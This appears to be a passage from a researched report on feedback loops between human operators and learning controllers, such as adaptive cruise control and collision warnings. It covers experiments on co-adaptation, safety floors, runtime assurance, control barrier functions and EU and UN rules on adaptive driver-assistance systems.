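Risk compensation alone would not produce this spiral. Drivers who compensate restore some margin when the controller uses it up, so their p is negative. Under Wilde's strict homeostasis, p would be −1, and the total would stay at 10 whatever the controller did.

For p to be positive, the operator must become less careful as the controller uses up margin. Habit, growing trust and a rising override threshold could all cause this. A driver might well show both signs of p, slowing down after a change that feels dangerous (negative) and relaxing during one too gradual to notice (positive).

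The sign of q depends on what the controller learns from. In Xu and colleagues' overtaking data, every override was a press on the accelerator, because pressing the brake switches the cruise control off. They also excluded overtakes in which the driver accepted the car's own acceleration. Drivers overrode most often when the car was slow and close behind another vehicle, so the controller learns to accelerate harder where there is least room. That suggests a positive q, although passing quickly also shortens the time spent beside the other car.

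Other controllers might learn to drive more cautiously. Schwager and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether people want a car to drive as they do or more defensively. If people prefer a more defensive car, a controller that learns from their corrections while it is driving would keep a larger safety margin than one that copies their manual driving.

Counting overrides won't reveal either sign. The cruise control that Zhao and colleagues built reduced overrides by up to 62.8%, but overrides would fall whether drivers had taught the car to keep a longer gap or a shorter one. Repeated overrides are also ambiguous. On most of the route, one driver in Schwager and colleagues' trial corrected the car only during the first drive, but kept correcting it at two places where the speed limit rose. The driver may have wanted a higher speed each time, but the algorithm moves only about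 halfway toward each pedal correction, so a driver whose preferred speed stayed the same would also have to press the pedal several times.

### Three ways for a machine to adapt

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments, each with 20 people, in which a person and a machine adapted to each other. The person moved a mouse or a finger from side to side to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's position and on a second position, which the machine controlled and the person couldn't see. The machine's goal was to minimise a different function of the same two positions. This function was lowest at a different combination, so the two goals partly conflicted.

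The machine adapted differently in each experiment:

- **Following its cost downhill.** During each 40-second trial, the machine kept moving in whichever direction lowered its cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest setting it stayed still, and at the fastest it copied the person's position.
- **Predicting the person.** The machine ran trials in pairs and shifted its position slightly in one of each pair. From the difference it estimated how the person reacted to it, then chose the best response to that reaction.
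- **Testing its own influence.** The machine again ran trials in pairs, but varied how strongly it followed the person's movements. It then adjusted that strength in the direction that lowered its own cost.

The table gives the costs at the outcomes that game theory predicts, calculated from the formulas used in the experiments. Lower is better.

| Predicted outcome | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
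|---|---|---|
| Machine stays still | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Machine copies the person | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine predicts the person | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine tests its own influence | 0.096 | 0 |

People's behaviour moved toward these predictions in all three experiments. In the first experiment, faster adaptation helped the person and, on these figures, did not raise the machine's cost. Prediction helped the person further but raised the machine's cost, although the change in the two positions was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, the pair reached the machine's optimum, which left the person worse off, and the machine's final cost was not significantly above its minimum.

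The third method changes which position is best for the person. In theory, the machine ends up moving 5/11 as far as the person does. When the machine responds this way, the bar is shortest if the person stays at zero, which is also where the machine's cost is lowest. The person is still making the best available choice. The method requires a record of the machine's cost but no information about the person's goal.

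People did worse at the machine's optimum than they would have with a machine that copies, but better than with a machine that never moved. Adaptation can therefore serve the machine's goal and still leave the person better off than no adaptation would.

The main lesson for learning controllers is that the learning rule can determine where the human and machine end up, even when the task and both their goals stay the same. If designers had the machine minimize the number of overrides, as in RLIF, the third method might lead people toward driving that they rarely override, whether or not it is safe.

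The experiments don't show that a pair drifts toward danger, because the task had no hazard and no boundary to cross. A tall bar did no harm, and participants received the same two dollars however they performed. Sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes, too short for skills to fade or for the kind of trust that takes months to build. The claim about drivers also depends on a shift in preference, which couldn't happen here because Chasnov and colleagues told people what to aim for. The first experiment compared a machine that adapted with one that didn't, but none of the three experiments held the person's behaviour constant.

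### A machine that finds the person's optimum

Two of the same researchers later tested a machine that shared the person's goal. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), 140 people worked with the machine to keep a circle as small as possible. The machine could measure the person's movements but not the circle's size.

In the simplest version, which 80 people played, the machine alternated between staying still for one trial and following the person's movements in the next. When it followed, people could pull it toward a position that made the circle smaller, and it then stayed where they had pulled it. According to the equations, its error should halve each time. The results matched simulations closely, and the more complicated versions also converged.

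So two adapting partners can settle quickly on what the person wants, whether or not that is safe.

### Warnings that adjust to distraction

Studies of drivers come closer to a real hazard, but they mostly cover only the operator's reaction. In *Adverse Behavioral Adaptation to Adaptive Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Reinmueller, Kiesel and Steinhauser (2020) had 48 people drive a simulator while doing another task in the car. Each person used two collision warnings, one that always sounded at a fixed time before a predicted collision and one that sounded earlier if it detected that the driver was distracted.

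No emergency occurred for most of the experiment, so drivers knew about the earlier warnings almost entirely from the description they had received. Even so, their shortest time gap and shortest time to collision were significantly shorter with the adjusting system. Drivers who could see whether the system classified them as distracted also spent more time on the other task.

At the end, the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly. Reinmueller's dissertation, *Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance* (2019), reports that distracted drivers reacted faster with the earlier warning, but that the situation was generally no less critical. It suggests that drivers who got the later warning compensated by braking harder. The shorter gaps could also have offset some of the benefit.

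These drivers took more risk because they expected more protection. This is compensation, so p is negative. The study is good evidence that people respond to how a system adjusts to them, but not that they would also take more risk as a controller became less protective. The warning followed a fixed rule that did not change in response to the shorter gaps, so the study lacked the controller's side of the loop.

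Another experiment in the dissertation tested how drivers' knowledge of a signal's rule affects their reactions. On a test track, 46 people heard a sound, accompanied by a vibration if they were talking to a passenger. Sometimes the vibration was missing during a conversation. Drivers who knew the rule then reacted more slowly than distraction and the weaker signal could explain, while those who didn't know it showed no such effect. A learning controller could cause the same problem whenever it changed and the driver still expected its earlier behaviour.

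Keeping drivers informed might prevent that. Many of the people who tried Schwager and colleagues' learning speed control wanted to know more about why it chose its speeds. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) found that people can teach robots better when the robots show what they have learned, but that people also trust such robots more. A display of what the car has learned could therefore make the driver's corrections better but less frequent.

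### A month with a collision-avoidance system

Longer use can also widen the margin. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) had 42 people overtake slower cars in a simulator over four weekly stages. If a driver began to pull out when another car was too close in the next lane, the system stiffened the steering wheel or, in the most dangerous case, took over the steering.

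Each stage included 168 dangerous overtakes. Muslim and Itoh counted a time to collision of less than one second as a crash and one to two seconds as a near-crash, so their figures measure safety margins.

| Stage | Support and training | Crashes | Near-crashes among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system | 77 | 46% |
| 2 | System, with a two-page manual | 26 | 38% |
| 3 | System, with illustrated training | 8 | 19% |
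| 4 | System, with practical training | 0 | 13% |

Drivers seemed to work against the system at first. They turned the wheel further in the second stage than they had without help, but by the fourth they turned it much less. Their self-rated understanding of the system rose throughout. Their trust rose in the third stage and fell in the fourth, at the edge of statistical significance, while their results kept improving. Better cooperation therefore doesn't seem to require trust to keep growing.

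Training and experience increased together, so the study can't separate their effects. Drivers also met the same kinds of hazard repeatedly. The crash count without the system makes the improvement look larger than it would be on most roads, because 35 of those 77 crashes involved a car that the simulator hid completely from the driver.

Muslim and Itoh told drivers what speed to keep and how close to get before overtaking. Their drivers therefore had little opportunity to offset extra protection by following more closely, as Reinmueller's drivers could, so the two results are compatible. Muslim and Itoh's system also followed a fixed rule, so the margins grew because drivers learned to use the system, not because both the drivers and the system learned.

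*Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a simulator experiment that came closer to two-way adaptation. The strength of the steering guidance varied with muscle activity in the driver's forearm. One version reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane, compared with manual driving and with guidance of fixed strength. This is another case in which safety margins widened, but the researchers did not observe drivers' grip and the guidance adapting to each other.

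Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a study by Miller and Boyle in which drivers who had used lane keeping kept taking long glances away from the road after they returned to manual driving. Such habits could affect even what a controller learns when it learns only from manual driving.

### Errors that pass between people and AI

Research on judgement tasks provides better evidence that both reactions can be positive. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether the average expression in sets of 12 faces was more happy or more sad. Their answers were slightly biased. A neural network trained on those answers had a stronger bias, and new participants who saw the network's answers became more biased than they had been at first. This didn't happen when people interacted only with other people.

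In this experiment, the machine exaggerated a human error, and people's judgments then shifted toward the machine's. But this loop ran only once, and the people the machine influenced were not those who had supplied its training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or provoke resistance. The participants were also judging faces and in no danger, so they had no warning like the one a driver gets from feeling too close to a lorry.

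People can also keep making a machine's errors after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes earlier work by Vicente and Matute in which participants went on copying a biased AI's mistakes when they later worked alone, even on a task that people could do well without help. The later study found that warnings reduce this effect. The strength of the human reaction can therefore vary, and training or instructions might lower it.

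Studies in which both the human and the machine adapt rarely measure safety. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews work on tasks that include navigation, guessing games and Go, and many of the two-way studies it lists use task performance to evaluate the pair. A pair can perform better while getting closer to a limit, as a driver does by speeding up to arrive sooner.

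### An experiment that could decide the question

To find out whether the reactions reinforce each other, researchers would have to vary both. They could randomly assign drivers with adaptive cruise control to four groups, with the driver either free to adapt or constrained and the controller either learning or frozen.

All drivers would use a frozen controller for the first month while the researchers recorded the gap each one preferred. Free drivers could then override the controller as they liked. Constrained drivers would have to keep correcting the car to their first-month gap, with a display to remind them of it, so their controller would learn from a fixed preference.

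With p and q both at 0.5, the model predicts these losses of margin in the long run:

| | Controller frozen | Controller learning |
|---|---|---|
| Operator constrained | 20 | 25 |
| Operator free | 25 | 40 |

If the effects only added up, the last figure would be 30. Researchers can calculate the difference from the four groups:

extra loss = (free, learning) − (free, frozen) − (constrained, learning) + (constrained, frozen)

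Here the extra loss is 40 − 25 − 25 + 20 = 10. A positive result would support the claim, a result near zero would mean that the two losses add up, and a negative one would mean that operator and controller restrain each other. Because the extra loss is zero after the first round and only 5 after the second, the experiment would have to last for many months and several rounds of learning, or it could miss a real effect.

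Crash rates would be too crude a measure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) compares how often drivers crashed in a staged emergency in their first and fourth sessions. The rate fell from 100% to 66.7% among drivers using two assistance systems together, and from 91.7% to 75% among drivers with no assistance. None of the changes was statistically significant. The percentages would fit groups of 12, in which one driver changes the rate by about 8 percentage points.

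Researchers should instead record the gap continuously, adjust for speed and grip, and examine the worst moments as well as the average. They would also need cameras to record where drivers look, because constrained drivers must keep a fixed gap but could still use up margin by watching the road less.

If drivers' changes in gap have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds and the extra loss is 0.2 seconds, the experiment would need about 125 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that loss. For an extra loss of 0.1 seconds, it would need about 500 in each group. That would be expensive for a university, but carmakers already collect data from far more cars.

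A cheaper first step would be to estimate p and q separately. Engineers can estimate q without drivers by giving the learning software recorded overrides with slightly shorter gaps and measuring how far its settings move. To estimate p, they could randomly assign drivers different gaps for several months, as in the test for b. If either p or q were close to zero, the reactions could hardly reinforce each other.

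On public roads, the researchers would have to set a minimum gap to protect participants and other road users. If many drivers reached that minimum, the experiment would underestimate how far the driver and automation would have shortened the gap without it.

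## Which limits should adaptation not be allowed to cross?

Engineers can set a safety floor, a minimum margin that neither learning nor personalisation may reduce, and let the controller adapt freely above it. This limits the loss of margin even though nobody has yet measured how strongly operators and learning controllers reinforce each other's part in that loss.

### What a controller may learn

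Comfort and style are usually safe to personalise. The minimum margin, the maximum load and the minimum amount of monitoring are not.

| System | Free to adapt | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Preferred gap above the minimum, smoothness of braking | Minimum gap for the current speed and grip |
| Plant controller | When to change the load, and how gradually | Maximum load |
| Attention warning | Sound, brightness, wording | Longest time the driver may look away |

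Zhao and colleagues' cruise control kept the gap to the car ahead within a fixed range, but Porsche's learning speed control could learn to break the speed limit.

A controller can adapt the timing of a collision warning to the driver's preference as long as the driver still has enough time to react and brake. Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to the warning and 2 seconds to brake. The warning must then come at least 3.5 seconds before the predicted collision, plus an allowance for slow reactions. The controller can learn whether the driver prefers a warning at 5 seconds or 4 seconds, but a warning at 3 seconds would be too late.

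Engineers have to derive that figure from reaction times and braking distances. If they based it on the warnings drivers had stopped complaining about, the minimum would shift with drivers' habits, much as the loading did in the earlier plant example.

### A simple controller that takes over

It is very hard to prove that a learning controller is safe, because it is complex and keeps changing. Runtime assurance avoids the need for that proof by placing a simpler safety system between the controller and the machine. One common design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

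- A high-performance controller does the normal work, with no guarantee of safety. This can be a learning controller.
- A safe controller, which is much simpler, can bring the system out of danger.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the monitor predicts where the next command would take the system and checks whether the safe controller could still recover from there. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

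The monitor has to predict where the system is heading, because a system can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Suppose a plant must stay below 100 degrees and its emergency cooling takes three minutes to stop a rise. If the controller is heating the plant by 1 degree a minute, the safe controller must take over by 97 degrees. If the controller later learns to heat by 2 degrees a minute, the safe controller must take over by 94 degrees.

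The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the learning controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the safety system again after the controller learns something new. The design therefore suits automation that changes in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the learning controller should have authority only while the assumptions behind the guarantee hold.

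The high-performance controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

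An abrupt takeover can wear out equipment or alarm passengers. If the monitor returns control too soon, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, so the F-16 system keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. It won't act if a subsystem it needs has failed, so pilots can lose it in degraded mode, just as they can lose envelope protection. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

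### Slowing down near the limit

A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach its limit, and the permitted speed shrinks with the margin. For the plant, a simple version is

permitted rise per minute = rate × (limit − temperature)

With a limit of 100 degrees and a rate of 0.1 per minute, the rule gives these values:

| Temperature | Margin | Permitted change per minute |
|---|---|---|
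| 80 | 20 | rise of up to 2 degrees |
| 90 | 10 | rise of up to 1 degree |
| 99 | 1 | rise of up to 0.1 degrees |
| 100 | 0 | no rise |
| 101 | −1 | fall of at least 0.1 degrees |

As the last row shows, the rule also brings the plant back if something has pushed it past the limit.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes how a filter applies such a rule. The filter selects the permitted command closest to the controller's. If the controller commands a rise of 0.4 degrees a minute, the filter allows it at 90 degrees but reduces it to 0.1 at 99 degrees. Some earlier methods were much stricter because they never let the margin shrink, so a plant at 90 degrees could not go to 91, even though 91 is safe.

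If the controller always heats as fast as the rule permits, the plant's temperature rises from 90 degrees to 96.3 after 10 minutes, 99 after 23 and 99.9 after 46, but in theory never reaches 100.

In practice, the guarantee depends on frequent checks and a good model of the plant. If the filter set the heating only once every 15 minutes, a plant at 90 degrees could rise by 1 degree a minute and reach 105 before the next check. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances, the guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the original safe region. If a fault added 0.5 degrees a minute that was missing from the filter's model, the plant could settle at 105 degrees, where the cooling the rule requires would just cancel the extra heat. Engineers who expect a disturbance of this size could set the filter's limit at 95 to keep the true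 temperature at or below 100.

The rate needs as much protection as the limit. If the controller could learn to raise the rate from 0.1 to 0.5, the plant could heat up by 5 degrees a minute at 90 degrees, perhaps faster than the cooling could handle.

### Does the floor become the normal operating point?

A floor does not remove the pressure to save time, money or effort, so on Rasmussen's account work should keep migrating until it reaches the floor and then stay there. The plant that always heats as fast as the rule permits does this, staying above 99 degrees after the first 23 minutes.

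Operating at the floor is usually riskier than operating well above it, so the time spent there affects overall risk. Suppose a plant has 1 accident per million hours in normal operation and 10 per million at the floor. If it spends 1% of its time at the floor, the average is 1.09 per million hours. If it spends half its time there, the average is 5.5, about five times as high, even though the plant has never gone below the floor.

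One remedy is to set the floor at a level where the company would accept continuous operation. Another is to also limit the time spent near the floor, for example to 1% of operating hours, and to freeze learning if the joint system exceeds that. The necessary records are easy to collect. Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing designs by counting the seconds for which the backup is in control, and the same count could reveal migration toward the limit. If the backup was in control for 2 minutes in January and 20 in June, the joint system has probably moved closer to the limit, even if nobody has had an accident.

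Engineers also have to decide what the controller learns from these takeovers. If the training data label a takeover by the backup as ordinary successful operation, the controller may learn to rely on takeovers. Marking the moments before each one as bad, as Spencer and colleagues did with human overrides, should reduce that risk. The monitor doesn't get tired or distracted, so its takeovers should be more consistent than a person's.

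### Does a visible floor invite more risk?

Operators who know a backup will step in may be less careful. Drivers in Reinmueller and colleagues' simulator followed the car ahead more closely when they expected earlier warnings. Similarly, someone who knows a safe controller will take over at 97 degrees might stop watching at 90.

The F-16 system gives pilots little reason to rely on it, because its designers wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would have. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and began to pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers measured how much later each recovery could have started without the aircraft hitting the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A pilot who left an ordinary pull-up to the system would have to wait past the point where pilots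 normally feel uncomfortable, then endure five times the force of gravity. By the same reasoning, drivers should be less tempted to rely on late, hard emergency braking than on early, smooth braking. However, a late intervention leaves less room for error.

Engineers would need to be careful if they repeated the 1995 study, because pilots who had flown with the system for years might feel comfortable until 1 second before the last possible moment. If the engineers then tuned the system to act later, they would be letting the pilots' adaptation reduce the margin.

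Hiding the safety floor from operators should reduce risk compensation, but hidden interventions can confuse them. Pilots came to trust the F-16 system partly because of training and cockpit displays, and partly because they could switch it off. They can also choose between a "norm" setting and a "min" setting, which has smaller safety buffers for flying close to the ground. The system is therefore not strictly a safety floor, because pilots can reduce or remove its protection.

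Pilots were given this freedom for a practical reason. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. A floor that operators can't switch off needs an even lower rate of false interventions, or operators will look for ways around it.

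Even if operators compensate fully, they can use up only the margin above the floor, although attention needs a floor of its own.

### What if conditions change?

A fixed number can be too lax on one day and too strict on the next. The highest speed from which a car can stop in the clear road ahead, ignoring reaction time, is

speed = √(2 × braking × distance)

With 50 metres of clear road and braking of 8 metres per second squared on a dry surface, a car can brake to a stop from at most 28 metres per second, or about 102 km/h. If rain halves the braking, the maximum falls to 72 km/h. A speed cap based on the dry figure would be dangerous in the rain, and one based on the wet figure would slow the car needlessly on most days.

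Engineers can avoid this by keeping the rule fixed and letting the speed limit change. The car must always be able to stop within the clear road ahead, so the permitted speed depends on the current grip. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, apply a similar idea to mobile robots that follow a path. Their system calculates the safe region for the current context while the robot runs and can switch between several backup controllers. It stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) pursues the same goal for systems that engineers can't model exactly.

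However, a floor that adapts could drift. To prevent this, it should depend only on physical conditions, such as grip, load and visibility, and never on what operators have tolerated or how long ago the last accident was. Jäger and colleagues derive their safe regions from work done at the design stage, so the robot doesn't have to learn its limits from experience. When sensors can't detect whether a road is wet, the car should treat it as wet.

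### Floors for people

A company can set minimum levels for staffing and practice as well as for equipment. These minimums should be based on what people must do when the automation fails. In the earlier control room, software handled half of the 20 alarms an hour. If each alarm needs 5 minutes of attention, the operators have 50 minutes of work an hour, which one person can just manage. If the software fails, the work rises to 100 minutes an hour, so the minimum is two operators, unless a second can arrive quickly enough.

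EU law sets one such minimum. Under the AI Act (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), nobody may act on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate checks should keep either person from relying on the other.

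Flying hours are easy to count but can be a misleading measure of manual practice, since the pilot flying Air France 447 had probably flown very few of his by hand. A better minimum standard would be a performance test, such as recovering from an unexpected loss of automation in a simulator within 40 seconds. The average recovery time is also worth recording, because if it rises from 20 seconds to 30, everyone may still pass even though the operators have lost half of their average margin.

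### Measuring the joint margin

Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety is a property of the whole control loop, so the same state can be safe with one controller and unsafe with another. In a driver-assistance system, the driver is the backup controller, so the size of the safe region depends on how quickly the driver can respond.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the automation misses it. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the driver avoids a collision by starting to brake before the time gap runs out. The table shows the margin in seconds, which is the time gap minus the driver's response time.

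| | Driver responds in 1 second | Driver responds in 1.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Factory gap of 2 seconds | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Learned gap of 1.5 seconds | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Engineers would find the learned gap safe with an attentive driver and the factory gap safe with a less attentive one. They would discover the collision only by testing the learned gap with the less attentive driver. The two effects simply add up here, so separate floors can fail even if the operator and controller don't reinforce each other.

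The car could restore the margin by lengthening the gap whenever the driver looks away, but drivers might then look away for longer. Bringing their attention back to the road avoids that problem. Either way, the car has to estimate the driver's response time, and a camera can show where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road.

### The rules in late 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. A cruise control that shortens the gap to the car ahead and then learns from drivers who have got used to the shorter gap would have such a loop. However, it is unclear whether a short gap counts as a "biased" output, and the clause sets no minimum margin.

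This clause does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), shows that by October 2026 only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply with the high-risk rules had been published, on quality management.

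Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to cars, aircraft or machinery, which have their own laws. For machinery, the European Commission must add matching requirements that apply by August 2028. The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside assessment of safety components that change their own behaviour through machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary.

Developers of the systems the Act does cover can also use it to limit learning. They can include planned changes in the initial safety assessment. An unplanned change that affects compliance counts as a "substantial modification". A developer could therefore declare the range within which a controller may learn and treat anything outside it as a new design.

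Hobbs and colleagues explain that designers of commercial aircraft must meet strict safety requirements for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. This standard suits broken parts better than gradual adaptation, because a controller that slowly narrows the safety margin while working as designed has not failed in the usual sense. When the EU writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must now take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, including the clause on feedback loops.

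UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, sets minimum requirements for cars that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Its introduction says that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less over time. The car must therefore check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must bring itself to a stop. These minimum requirements for monitoring cover only physical signs of attention because, according to the regulation, current systems can't directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered.

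Regulators are now reconsidering part of that floor. In 2026, a UN working party approved a draft that gives carmakers more scope for hands-off driving and strengthens driver monitoring, and sent it for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that Norway welcomed the better monitoring but feared that the other changes would bring these systems too close to full automation. A separate proposal from April, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars stop prompting drivers to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on roads similar to highways. Monitoring drivers' eyes well instead of their hands need not reduce safety, since drivers can hold the wheel without watching the road. But to know whether the change had lowered the floor, regulators would need to compare how quickly drivers take over after months of use under each arrangement.
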